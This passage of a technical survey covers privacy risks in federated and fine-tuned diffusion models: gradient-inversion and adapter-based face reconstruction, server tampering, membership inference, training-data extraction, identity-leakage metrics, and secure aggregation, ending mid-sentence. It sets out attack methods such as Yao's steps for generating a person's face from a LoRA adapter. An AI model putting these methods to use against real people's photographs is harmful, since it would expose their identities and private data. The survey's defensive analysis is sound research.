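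An attacker can also improve a poor reconstruction. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to correct the errors of a particular attack. The operator computes the updates that public photographs would produce and runs the attack on those updates. The diffusion model learns to turn each flawed reconstruction into the original photograph. The operator then applies the model to reconstructions of the client's photographs.

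GUIDE was tested on a face-recognition network that had made five passes over 16 photographs at 128 × 128 pixels. The results were scored with DreamSim, a measure of visual difference designed to agree with human judgement, where lower means more alike. The existing attack, ROG, scored 0.56, and GUIDE reduced this to 0.30. When the client's photographs came from a different dataset than the one used to train the correcting model, GUIDE reduced the score from 0.54 to 0.37.

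Carletti and colleagues suggest that some of these faces may be recognisable, but they did not test this with face recognition. The underlying attack recovers only a 32 × 32 picture, which has a sixteenth as many pixels as the final image. The correcting model fills in the rest using what it learned from other people's faces, so sharp detail in the eyes and skin is not evidence of what the client's face looked like.

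Large batches do not always protect images either. Carletti and colleagues also improved the Cocktail Party Attack, which targets fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. The attack treats a layer's gradient as a mixture of signals, one per image, and separates them statistically. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, the improved attack had a DreamSim score of 0.40 with four images per batch and 0.44 with 256. The classifier under attack condensed each image into a single list of numbers and passed that list through fully connected layers. The usual U-Net for diffusion has no such layer for the whole image, so the attack would need substantial changes to work on it.

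### Producing a person's face from an adapter

If an adapter is trained on one person, the operator can generate images of that person without reconstructing any photograph, as long as it has the right prompt. With a shared word vector, as in RELIC, the operator can put the vector directly into a prompt. With a DreamBooth-style adapter, the user can keep the placeholder word secret, for example by choosing a random string of letters.

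Yao (2024), in *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights*, showed that this secret gives little protection. The attack uses a second network that reads the adapter and produces a substitute for the encoded prompt:

1. The attacker takes public photographs of many people and fine-tunes an adapter for each of them.
2. For each adapter, the second network converts every LoRA matrix into a vector. A pretrained text encoder combines these vectors into one embedding, in the form that the image generator expects from a prompt.
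3. The adapted generator uses this embedding to denoise noisy photographs of the same person. The attacker adjusts the second network to reduce the error.
4. To attack a client, the attacker feeds the client's adapter into the finished network and generates an image from the resulting embedding.

Fine-tuning an adapter from the start for each update of the second network would be slow. Yao therefore updated the network after every fine-tuning step and gave it the number of steps the adapter had trained for, so that it could also learn from partly trained adapters.

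The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CelebA-HQ. Yao trained the second network on images of 5,000 people and tested it on other people, typically with three to six photographs each. A face-recognition model matched 99% of the attack's images to the right person, the same rate as for images generated with the correct prompt. Two gradient-matching attacks reached about 1%, and no more than 3% with other learning rates. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Yao's attack reached 97%.

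Sending only part of the adapter gave little protection. The attack was right 88% of the time when given 32 of the 128 matrices and 91% with 64, but only 1% with a single matrix. Sending half of each adapter, as some federated methods do, should therefore not be relied on to hide a face, although Yao did not test any of these methods.

Yao also tested two methods of training with differential privacy, DPDM and DPGM. The table shows how often face recognition found the right person.

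| Method | ε | Images from the correct prompt | Images from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 99% | 99% |
| DPDM | 10 | 96% | 74% |
| DPDM | 2 | 91% | 3% |
| DPDM | 0.1 | 88% | 3% |
| DPGM | 10 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 2 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 0.1 | 97% | 71% |

Yao concludes that no existing defence stops the attack without ruining the adapter. The DPDM result at ε = 2 seems to contradict this, since the attack nearly always failed while the legitimate user still got the right face 91% of the time. Yao bases the conclusion on sample pictures, where models trained with DPDM did not produce the intended face, and on a drop in general image similarity from 0.88 to 0.73. If the pictures are typical, the face-recognition score must be unreliable in this setting, which would also weaken the headline result of 99%. Testing with several independent recognition models, as in *IDDM*,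 would help settle this.

The attack is still convincing because it needs little. The base model is public, and the attacker can train on photographs of strangers. The attacker mainly needs to know how the client fine-tuned the adapter, and in federated learning the server usually sets that procedure. However, Yao attacked finished adapters, each trained on one person for 1,000 steps from the public model. Yao did not test adapters trained on photographs of hundreds of patients, which may not correspond to any one identity.

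### When the server tampers with the model

A malicious operator can design the model so that its gradients contain the images in readable form. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters in transformers. The operator changes the frozen weights so that each image patch passes through the network almost unaltered, and marks each patch's position with very large numbers. The adapter's starting matrix A contains only zeros and a few ones, arranged so that the gradient of each column of B comes mostly from one chosen patch. The operator then recovers the patch by dividing that gradient by a known constant and subtracting the position marker, much as in the three-pixel example.

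An adapter of rank 4 reveals up to four patches per matrix, and using several layers reveals more, so a low rank is not a safeguard. On small CIFAR pictures, the average LPIPS was about 0.2, and Sami and colleagues judged the recovered images to be close to the originals. They did not test faces or image generators. The tampered model performs its real task badly, but the attack needs only one round, so the operator may have the data before anyone notices.

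Clients who fine-tune a public model such as Stable Diffusion can guard against this kind of tampering by downloading the frozen weights from the publisher and checking that the server's copy is identical. They should also inspect the starting adapter, since a matrix of almost all zeros looks nothing like the usual random values.

### Defences against gradient inversion

Compressing updates to save bandwidth discards information, but it did not reliably protect images in the face test of Carletti and colleagues. Discarding all but the largest 5% of an update's entries left GUIDE's DreamSim score at 0.30, the same as with no defence. Rounding each entry to 3 bits raised the score to 0.53, meaning that the reconstructions resembled the original images clearly less. In both cases, the attacker had retrained the correcting model on reconstructions from compressed updates. The 8-bit rounding that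 Vora and colleagues used for diffusion models keeps far more detail than 3-bit rounding, so it probably offers little protection.

Badiya and colleagues found that limiting the overall size of an update also did little, lowering the SSIM on CIFAR-10 only from 0.79 to 0.77. Strong random noise lowered it to 0.03, but noise also reduces the trained model's accuracy.

Ren and Zhang tried to reduce this cost with a method called NODE. The client adds noise n that is perpendicular to its gradient g:

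g′ = g + n, where n ⊥ g and ‖n‖ = ‖g‖ · tan θ

The angle θ between the true gradient and the one sent is fixed. Ren and Zhang set its cosine to 0.2 or 0.1, which makes the noise about 5 or 10 times as long as the gradient. Because the noise is perpendicular to the gradient, a small enough training step still reduces the loss as much as it would without noise. The noise also shrinks with the gradient, so it does not overwhelm the last stages of training.

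They compared NODE with six other defences on classifiers. The table shows the results for chest X-rays under CI-Net, the most successful attack against the unprotected model.

| Defence | Accuracy of the classifier | SSIM of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Soteria, which masks part of the last layer's gradient | 89.0% | 0.96 |
| Outpost | 87.9% | 0.92 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.2% | 0.85 |
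| Pruning of small entries | 86.1% | 0.36 |
| Gaussian noise, stronger setting | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| Gradient dropout | 86.2% | 0.08 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 |

Several defences that worked well against older attacks failed against CI-Net. Soteria, for example, had reduced the SSIM to less than 0.04 under three older attacks. A defence that stops a simple pixel search may therefore fail against an attacker with a good generative model. NODE had the best combination of accuracy and protection in these tests. However, the networks used sigmoid activations, which make gradient inversion easier, and the tests did not include faces or diffusion models.

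Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE can match the differential privacy guarantee of ordinary Gaussian noise, but this appears to be wrong. The gradient that the client sends always forms the same angle with the true one. An operator can therefore test a guess at the photographs, noise and steps by computing the gradient they would produce and checking its angle with the one sent. A wrong guess would almost never give exactly that angle, so the guarantee cannot hold. An attacker who knew the angle could also search for images that produce it, which ordinary gradient matching does not do.

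### When reconstruction is realistic

The table compares the conditions of the main attacks that do not require a tampered model.

| Attack | Target | Images behind the update | Training steps | What the operator also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDM | diffusion model | 1 | 1 | the noise, the step and a trained model |
| GIDM+ | diffusion model | 1, at 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | – |
| Yao | adapter for one person | usually 3–6 | 1,000 | photographs of other people and the training procedure |
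| Badiya and colleagues | classifier adapter | 1–4 for good results | 1 | extra components in the model, a face generator and the labels |
| GUIDE with ROG | face-recognition network | 16 | 5 | photographs of other people and the training settings |

Conditions are very different in full federated training of a diffusion model. In the CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues, each client had about 32,500 photographs and took more than 2,500 training steps per round. Those photographs contain about 400 million pixel values, and the private noise in one round adds another 2 billion values. The update has only 14.9 million numbers, so it cannot determine all the photographs, even in principle. It could still contain enough information to recover a few unusual ones, but none of the attacks above has been shown to do so under these conditions.

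A phone with 36 photographs is much less protected. At the same resolution, the photographs have about 440,000 values, and five passes add about 2.2 million values of noise. The update has several times as many values as both together. A search might still fail, but not because the update contains too little information. The risk is highest when the client sends a gradient after a single step on one photograph, especially early in training. Badiya and colleagues found that their attack became less effective in later rounds.

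So far, faces have been accurately reconstructed from updates to whole diffusion models only in the laboratory, and this depends on the operator knowing the noise. Clients can make reconstruction much harder by choosing the noise themselves and by training on many photographs of different people before sending an update. Neither precaution helps someone who sends an adapter trained on their own face. Yao's attack was also a laboratory test, on celebrity photographs, but its conditions are close to normal practice, so clients should consider such an adapter as sensitive as a portrait.

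## What the finished model reveals about the people in its training data

The finished model would depend on the clients' photographs even if nobody saw a client's update. Its users might be able to generate a near-copy of a photograph, work out that a photograph was in the training data, or produce new pictures of a recognisable person. Copying or detecting individual photographs is difficult with a model trained on more than a hundred million images, but much easier with one fine-tuned on a small collection, which is what a client with face photographs usually has.

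### Copies, membership and likeness

A model copies a photograph when it generates an almost identical image. An attacker who obtains the copy learns everything the photograph shows, including the background, even without having seen the photograph before. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already has a photograph and learns only whether it was used to train the model. That can still be sensitive. If a clinic trains a generator on patients with one disorder, learning that someone's portrait was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

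A model can also produce a likeness, a new picture that shows a real person without copying any photograph. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a clearly recognisable picture that was not close to any training image. They did not count this as copying, but noted that such pictures could harm privacy. A model can therefore pass a test for copies and still generate a recognisable picture of a patient when asked.

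### Near-copies from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues also made the best-known search for copies. (Nicholas Carlini is one of the paper's three lead authors, and later work usually cites it under his name.) They attacked a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images:

1. They looked for training images with many near-duplicates and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
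2. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all, starting from different random noise each time.
3. Images that start from different noise normally differ. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the group as a probable copy.
4. They compared the candidates with the training images. A match required a typical pixel difference of at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

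This produced 94 matches. Inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye added more, and the paper gives a total of 109, although it also says that inspection added 13, which would make 107. In 58% of the copied images, the main subject was a recognisable person. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, but the search focused on duplicates and was very unlikely to find images that weren't heavily repeated.

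A model can copy an image that occurs only once in its training data. Nasr and colleagues found that Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion weights, copied 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried and three of the 500 most unusual images, each of which occurred only once. The same search found no copies of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset. In a clinical collection, the most unusual images might be those of patients with the rarest disorders.

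### Why the low count is not reassuring for small collections

In *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (Zhang, Qi and Zhao, 2023), clients send text prompts that describe their images, and the server uses Stable Diffusion to generate training data for a classifier. The paper cites the 109 near-copies among 175 million images as evidence of "extremely low privacy leakage risk". That figure is irrelevant to this system because the generator never trains on the clients' images and so cannot copy them. However, a prompt written for an individual photograph could still describe the person in it.

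The ratio of 109 to 175 million is also misleading as general evidence, because it compares distinct training images with generated ones. The search looked for at least ten nearly identical pictures per caption, so the model probably generated more than a thousand near-copies. About one caption in 3,200 led to a copy.

More importantly, the count describes a model trained on 160 million images, most of them used only a few times. Training an adapter for 1,000 steps on five portraits uses each portrait at least 200 times. Copying is more common even with a moderately small dataset. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models on halves of CIFAR-10, generated about a million images, and found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

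They found the CIFAR-10 copies by comparing the generated images with the training set, which an outsider could not do. As *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training data. The counts may therefore overstate what an outsider could recover. They may also understate how much the model has stored, since a search finds only the images it gets the model to generate.

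### Detecting whether a photograph was in the training data

The simplest membership test uses the training loss. If the model's error in predicting the noise added to a photograph is unusually small, the model probably trained on that photograph.

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, tested whether an attack could identify the faces a model was trained on. They trained a standard diffusion model for up to 500,000 steps on 1,000 portraits at 64 × 64 pixels, taken from FFHQ, a public dataset of 70,000. Using noise from diffusion step 200, the attack identified every training photograph at a reported false-positive rate of 0.01%. They compared these with only 1,000 other photographs, so the smallest rate above zero they could have measured was 0.1%. The result therefore means that the attack raised no false alarms in 1,000 cases, which is still near-perfect.

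The attack weakened as the dataset grew. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it found all of the training photographs in the set of 1,000, over 65% in a set of 10,000, and about 15% in a set of 30,000. Random guessing would find 10%. But the maximum number of training steps was the same for every set, so training could repeat each photograph in the largest set only a thirtieth as often as in the smallest. The experiment does not separate the effect of more faces from the effect of less repetition.

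Training a generator longer to get better pictures may also make its training images easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models at different points in training, using a stronger test that also requires training comparison models. As the FID improved, the share of training images they detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Training with differential privacy weakened Hu and Pang's attack, but it also ruined the pictures.

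The simple loss test hardly works on fine-tuned text-to-image models, which can predict noise well even for photographs they have never seen. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, therefore also use the captions. Their test, LoFIT, compares the model's prediction for the original caption with its predictions for other captions. Let r be the error with the original caption, and d the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it. The score is the average of

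v = (r · d) / ‖d‖

over many captions and noise samples. A negative v means that moving slightly towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. Training has already fitted the model to the original captions of its training images, so there is less room for such improvement, and v tends to be higher.

| Model | Training images tested | AUC, simple loss | AUC, LoFIT | Detected at 1% false positives, LoFIT |
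|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, tuned on Flickr30k | 10,000 | 0.524 | 0.935 | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, tuned on COCO | 2,500 | 0.527 | 0.954 | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, tuned on Pokémon | 416 | 0.576 | 0.896 | 27% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, tuned on Flickr30k | 10,000 | 0.514 | 0.978 | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, not fine-tuned | 6,400 | 0.527 | 0.602 | – |

The gap between the fine-tuned models and the one without fine-tuning is large, so an attack that fails on a public model may well succeed after a clinic has fine-tuned that model. Flickr30k and COCO contain captioned everyday photographs, and Cha and colleagues did not test face datasets. Their attacker also has the caption and can query the noise predictor directly.

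*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the finished pictures, provided that the attacker can choose the starting noise. After the last of Stable Diffusion's 1,000 noise steps, the original photograph still has a weight of 0.068, about eleven times its weight under the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The model can learn to use this faint trace. The attacker runs the public base model in reverse to turn a photograph into matching noise, then gives that noise and the photograph's caption to the fine-tuned model. If the result closely resembles the photograph, the photograph was probably in the training data.

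This attack reached an AUC of 0.905 and detected 21.8% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 portraits and the model trained on 100 of them. At those rates, the attack would correctly flag about 22 portraits and wrongly flag about 99. A flag would therefore be weak evidence that a particular person was in the training data, unless the attacker already had reason to suspect it.

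### Extracting photographs from personalised models

Many people publish models that they have fine-tuned on a few images, usually naming the public model they started from. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, use the difference between the two models to recover the images. They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution of images towards the new training images. Their method, FineXtract, continues in the same direction:

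prediction = tuned + (w − 1) · (tuned − original)

Here "tuned" and "original" are the noise predictions of the two models, and w sets how far the attacker moves from the original prediction in the direction of the tuned one. If the original model predicts 0.2 for one value, the tuned model predicts 0.3 and w is 3, the attacker uses 0.5. This exaggerates whatever the model learned during fine-tuning. The full method also uses the training caption. The attacker generates 50 pictures for each training image, groups similar ones, and keeps the most typical picture from each group.

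The table shows the share of training images that Wu and colleagues recovered. They used a copy-detection network to score similarity from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.7 as strict recoveries and scores above 0.6 as loose ones.

| Training images | DreamBooth, strict | DreamBooth, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 pictures of one object | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
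| 10 paintings by one artist | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Ten models published online | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

The paper's main figure of about 20% mostly reflects the loose threshold, but the rate for objects under the strict threshold is still far above the one in 3,200 for captions in the Stable Diffusion search, although the two studies defined a copy differently. Training images became harder to recover as their number grew. Heavily distorting them prevented most recoveries but left the model's pictures largely unusable.

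Wu and colleagues recovered far fewer exact images from LoRA adapters than from DreamBooth models, but they mainly tested art and objects, so the recovery rate for portraits could be quite different. Recovering fewer exact images also does not make a LoRA adapter safe for faces, since Yao generated the right person from an adapter almost every time without recovering any particular photograph.

### Reading an adapter's subject from its weights

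An adapter's weights can reveal what kind of subject it depicts before anyone generates a picture. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute developed such a method to find adapters made for producing child sexual abuse material, because generating images to check them may itself be illegal. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, start from a simplified adapter whose effect on a layer's input x is

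change in output = c · (a · x) · u

The vector a determines which inputs activate the adapter, u is the direction in which it changes the output, and c is its strength. Rescaling the adapter changes c but not u. For a real adapter, a standard matrix decomposition gives the strongest such direction in each layer. The researchers join each adapter's directions into one list of numbers and train a simple classifier on these lists.

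All the adapters used were harmless. With 300 adapters trained on faces of children, youths or adults, the classifier identified the age group with an AUC of 0.993. With 957 adapters in seven categories, such as faces, birds and textures, the AUC was 0.976. The method also partly recovered an adapter's subject when the adapter depicted it only in response to a secret trigger word.

The classifier recovers only a category, not a name, but the category can be sensitive. A similar classifier might recognise an adapter trained on patients with a particular syndrome, if the attacker could train enough example adapters.

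Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, look for a prompt that makes the adapter show its subject. They use the input side of the adapter, the counterpart of a in the formula, to find prompts that should activate it strongly, then generate pictures only from the best candidates and compare them with the base model's. The method is meant for moderators who cannot trust the uploader's description. The paper cites a study of the model-sharing site CivitAI that flagged 15.27% of 221,304 model files as targeting real people. A stranger could use the same search to find out what a private adapter depicts.

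### Measuring identity leakage with face recognition

The usual test for identity leakage counts a generated face as leaked if it matches its closest training photograph. Chance matches are a serious problem for this test when the training set is large. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, an unrelated face would match about 494 of the 494,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace, a common training set.

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to nine synthetic face datasets at that false-match rate. Nearly every synthetic face matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, even in datasets whose generators had never used it. The paper calls this "phantom leakage". The results also depended heavily on the recognition model. For the synthetic dataset HyperFace, the share of faces that matched someone in CelebA was 0.3% with one model, 57.4% with another and 97.4%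 with a third.

Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, takes account of how similar different real people are to each other. Let s be a synthetic face's similarity to the closest real face, and let r be a real face's similarity to the closest face of a different real person. Then

Scaled Overlap = 100 × the probability that s is greater than r

A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are as close to real people as real people are to one another, and a higher score indicates leakage. The score uses the average similarity from five recognition models. HyperFace scored almost zero against CelebA. The highest score was 93.3, for the CemiFace dataset, when the vectors of all the pictures of each synthetic person were averaged. Five of the 55 pictures of each person were copies of real photographs. Without these copies, the score was still 89 for the averaged identities but only 49 for single pictures.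 Someone who collects many pictures of the same synthetic person may therefore learn more about the people in the training data than they could from any single picture.

A dataset with a low Scaled Overlap can still expose individuals, because the score is an average. If 1% of the pictures in a dataset that scores 10 were replaced with real photographs, the score would rise to at most 10.9. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) looked for individual cases by ranking all pairs of real and synthetic faces by similarity and inspecting the top 1,500 for each of six datasets. It found convincing matches in all six, including DCFace and IDiff-Face, which both score below 50 on Scaled Overlap. DCFace's creators had already removed faces too similar to the training data.

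Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel kept only matches that several observers agreed on. They rejected pairs of young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart, and high-scoring images that contained no face. This inspection is slow and partly subjective, but it is more useful to the person concerned than an average over a million pictures. An auditor could use Scaled Overlap to detect widespread leakage and then inspect the closest pairs to find individual cases.

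### Filtering generated images

A developer can also check each generated image and discard those that resemble someone in the training data. *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* (Festag, 2026) tested this on photographs of irises, which identify people much as faces do. The generator was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 2,000 images of 704 people with a method based on DreamBooth. A score called the Cone of Privacy assessed whether someone could link a generated image to one particular person in the training data, and it detected over 97% of the risky images.

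The FID was 57.1 for all the generated images, 51.3 for those the filter rejected and 82.6 for those it kept, so the filter removed the images most like real ones. Removing the images closest to the original photographs tends to raise FID even if the remaining images look just as realistic, which explains part of the increase.

Filtering out generated faces that resemble training photographs works only while the developer controls the generator, because anyone with the weights can run it without the filter. The filter also requires access to the training photographs or features computed from them. In a federated system, each client would have to check the shared model's images against its own photographs. A client that reported matches to the server would reveal which generated faces resembled its patients or users.

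### When diffusion models memorise

The training objective itself favours memorisation. For a finite set of photographs x₁, x₂ and so on, the prediction with the lowest possible training loss is

f(x, t) = Σ pᵢ(x, t) · (x − √aₜ · xᵢ) / √(1 − aₜ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the noisy image x came from photograph i. A network that matched this formula exactly would generate only its training photographs. A useful face generator must therefore fall short of the lowest possible loss.

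One explanation is that the network is too small to store all its training data. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compares the training loss of a model that memorises with that of a model that generalises. In its simplified setting, the point at which memorising gives the lower loss predicts the network size at which trained models begin to copy. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on CIFAR-10 and church photographs, larger networks needed more training images before they stopped memorising. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) also predicts that adding data can move a model from memorising to generalising.

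Very large networks can also generalise if training stops early enough, so network size does not fully explain memorisation. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that several kinds of diffusion model, including Stable Diffusion, first learned to produce new images and only later began to memorise. The number of training steps before memorisation began was roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. If memorisation started after 100,000 steps with 10,000 faces, it would start after about 1,000 steps with 100 faces. With a fixed batch size, that is about the same number of passes over the data.

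This fits the results from attacks. A photograph that occurs 100 times in a dataset gets 100 times as much training per pass, which helps explain why the images that Stable Diffusion copied were mostly ones duplicated in its training data. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) suggests that most practical datasets are so large that memorising them would take longer than anyone trains. That is plausible for web-scale models, but not for a model fine-tuned on one family's photographs. Stopping early is an easy precaution for a group of clinics, but it helps less when the purpose of training is to learn one person's face.

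### Whether federated training changes memorisation

Federated averaging could reduce memorisation by diluting what each client's model has learned. If eight clinics hold equal numbers of photographs, each contributes only an eighth of the change in a round. But reaching the same quality may take more training, as it did for de Goede and colleagues, who trained their federated model on each clothing picture five times as often as their central one. The extra training could increase memorisation, so the net effect probably depends on the number of clients and how long each trains between averages.

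Duplicates are harder to remove in a federated system because clients cannot compare their photographs without revealing them. The same wedding portrait might be on 50 phones. In *PDFed* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2024), each participant compares the model's generated images with its own training images and stops training on any that the model has copied. Participants also score each new model for quality and novelty, and continue from the models that score best. *PDFed* reports that this reduces memorisation, but the system was designed to prevent copying, so the result does not show that ordinary federated averaging would have the same effect.

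*Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* did not measure copying, so the lower variety of its federated model's brain scans does not show whether averaging makes a model retain less about unusual people. A model can produce mostly typical images and still copy a few people. A direct test would train the same face generator centrally and by federated averaging, with the same number of passes through the data, and then attack both models. None of the studies described here did this.

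There is better evidence for keeping clear photographs away from the shared model. Patel and colleagues argue that their scheme limits memorisation because the shared model trains only on noised images. The protection depends on how much noise is added. Hu and Pang's membership test was still 81% accurate at step 600, where people could no longer recognise the face, but only 53% accurate at step 800, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their model had trained on clear photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about Patel and colleagues' scheme. However, attacks on that scheme also performed near chance on CelebA when clients noised their photographs to step 850.

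## Hiding individual updates from the server

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server's operator does not need to see any individual update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides the individual updates and adds little overhead for a small group of institutions. Running a whole diffusion model on encrypted data is still too slow to be useful. Trusted hardware is much faster, but the clients then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Hiding updates also makes it harder to notice a client that sends bad ones, and it does not prevent people from learning about the training photographs from the finished model.

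### Secure aggregation with three clients

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which clients hide their updates with random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

Suppose clinics A, B and C have the values 4, 7 and 5 for one number in their updates. The server should learn only the sum, 16. Each pair of clinics agrees on a random mask, which one clinic adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All numbers wrap around at 100, so 105 becomes 5 and −12 becomes 88.

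| Clinic | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +31 (with B), +58 (with C) | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31 (with A), +12 (with C) | 88 |
| C | 5 | −58 (with A), −12 (with B) | 35 |

The server adds 93, 88 and 35 to get 216, which wraps around to 16. The operator can't learn anything about a clinic's true value from a single message, because the message is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 whatever that value is.

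Real clients round every number in the update to a whole number and mask each one this way. To keep the weighting by dataset size, each client multiplies its update by its number of photographs before masking it. The clients mask their photograph counts in the same way, and the server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of photographs. A mask has to be as long as the update, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short secret, which both expand into the same list of random-looking numbers.

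### When a client drops out

If clinic C goes offline before sending anything, the server has 93 + 88 = 181, which wraps around to 81. The correct sum for A and B is 11. The extra 70 comes from the masks that A and B share with C (58 and 12), which C's message would have cancelled.

To prepare for this, each client splits the secret behind its masks into shares at the start and gives one to each of the other clients. Any group of more than half the clients can rebuild the secret, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. The server collects the shares of C's secret from A and B, recalculates the two masks and subtracts 70.

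This would expose C's value if C were only slow. When its 35 arrived, the operator would already know the masks and could calculate 35 + 70 = 105, which wraps around to C's true value, 5. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore gave each client a second, private mask. If C's private mask is 40, it sends 75, and removing the shared masks leaves 45 instead of 5. The clients also hold shares of one another's private masks. For each client, the server may request the shared masks if that client dropped out or the private mask if it stayed, and honest clients never release both.

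The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. An operator could lie by telling some clients that a particular client had dropped out and others that it had stayed. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues require two thirds of the clients, rather than half, to rebuild a secret.

### Traffic and computing

With 16-bit numbers, secure aggregation multiplies each client's traffic by 1.73 when about 1,000 clients each send a million numbers, and by 1.98 when 16,000 clients each send 17 million. The increase is smaller for small groups. The CelebA run of de Goede and colleagues had five clients and 14.9 million weights, for which the formula of Bonawitz and colleagues gives a factor of 1.19, so a 30 MB upload would grow to 35 MB. Most of this increase occurs because the sum of five 16-bit numbers can need 19 bits. Keys and shares would more than double the upload for a word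 vector of 512 numbers, but only to about 2 KB.

Rounding may matter more than network traffic. All clients must round their updates on the same scale, or the sum is meaningless. In the study by Vora and colleagues, however, each client chose its own scale, and the images were clearly worse without these individual scales.

Masking also takes little computation when the clients are a few institutions. Each of the five CelebA clients would generate about 75 million random numbers per round, which takes very little work compared with more than 2,500 training steps. The work grows quickly with the number of clients, because every client shares a mask with every other. If 100 of 1,000 phones drop out, the server has to rebuild 90,000 masks. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) found that the running time of several such protocols rises rapidly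 with the dropout rate. Pairing each client with only some of the others is one way to reduce the work, according to the survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022).

### What the sum still reveals

A sum over only a few clients gives them little protection. In the example, when only A and B are left, A can calculate the sum, 11, from the new shared model and subtract its own value, 4, to get B's value, 7.

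The server's operator can also attack the sum itself. If five clients each take one training step on one photograph, the sum of their gradients is the same as the gradient of one client with five photographs, so the attacker has to invert a batch of five instead of one. In the tests of Badiya and colleagues, larger batches made reconstructions much worse, so secure aggregation helps, but it does not make the attack impossible. A successful attack would recover a face without showing which client it came from. This anonymity gives little protection if the face is recognisable, and none if all the clients photographed the same person, as in the RELIC experiment.

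A malicious operator can learn more by controlling who takes part. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator that combines one real client with simulated clients whose values are all zero, so that the sum is the real client's update. The operator could also run the same computation with and without one client and subtract the results. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version of the protocol that stays secure if an attacker controls up to a third of the devices, but an operator that can invent clients can exceed any such limit. Clinics that know each other can check the list of participants, but a phone has no way to verify that thousands of other phones exist.

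Clinics can also verify each other's keys without relying on the server. Phones usually exchange keys through the server, so a malicious operator could substitute its own keys and read the messages.

Even if everyone is honest, each client receives the averaged model, and people who use that model may be able to extract information about the training photographs. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) makes the same point about multi-party computation, which hides the training inputs but doesn't stop the trained model from revealing information about them.

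### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation with encrypted numbers. For example, a server can combine an encrypted 4 and an encrypted 7 into an encrypted 11 without learning any of the three numbers. In federated learning, clients can train on their own photographs as usual and encrypt only their updates, which the server then adds together.

The difficulty is deciding who holds the decryption key. If all clients have the same key, a single client that colludes with the operator exposes everyone's updates. The clients can instead split the key, but they have to generate it and decrypt the result together. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation* describes this as impractical for large groups.

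A client without enough computing power might want the server to run the whole model on encrypted images. Yao illustrates the cost by comparing 79.19 days for an encrypted forward pass of a diffusion model with 35 seconds for an unencrypted one. The longer figure comes from Chen, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Diffusion Model Using Homomorphic Encryption*, and is an estimate. They multiplied two matrices on an ordinary processor, which took 0.12 seconds unencrypted and 932 seconds encrypted. They then applied the same ratio to Stable Diffusion, which took 881 seconds unencrypted:

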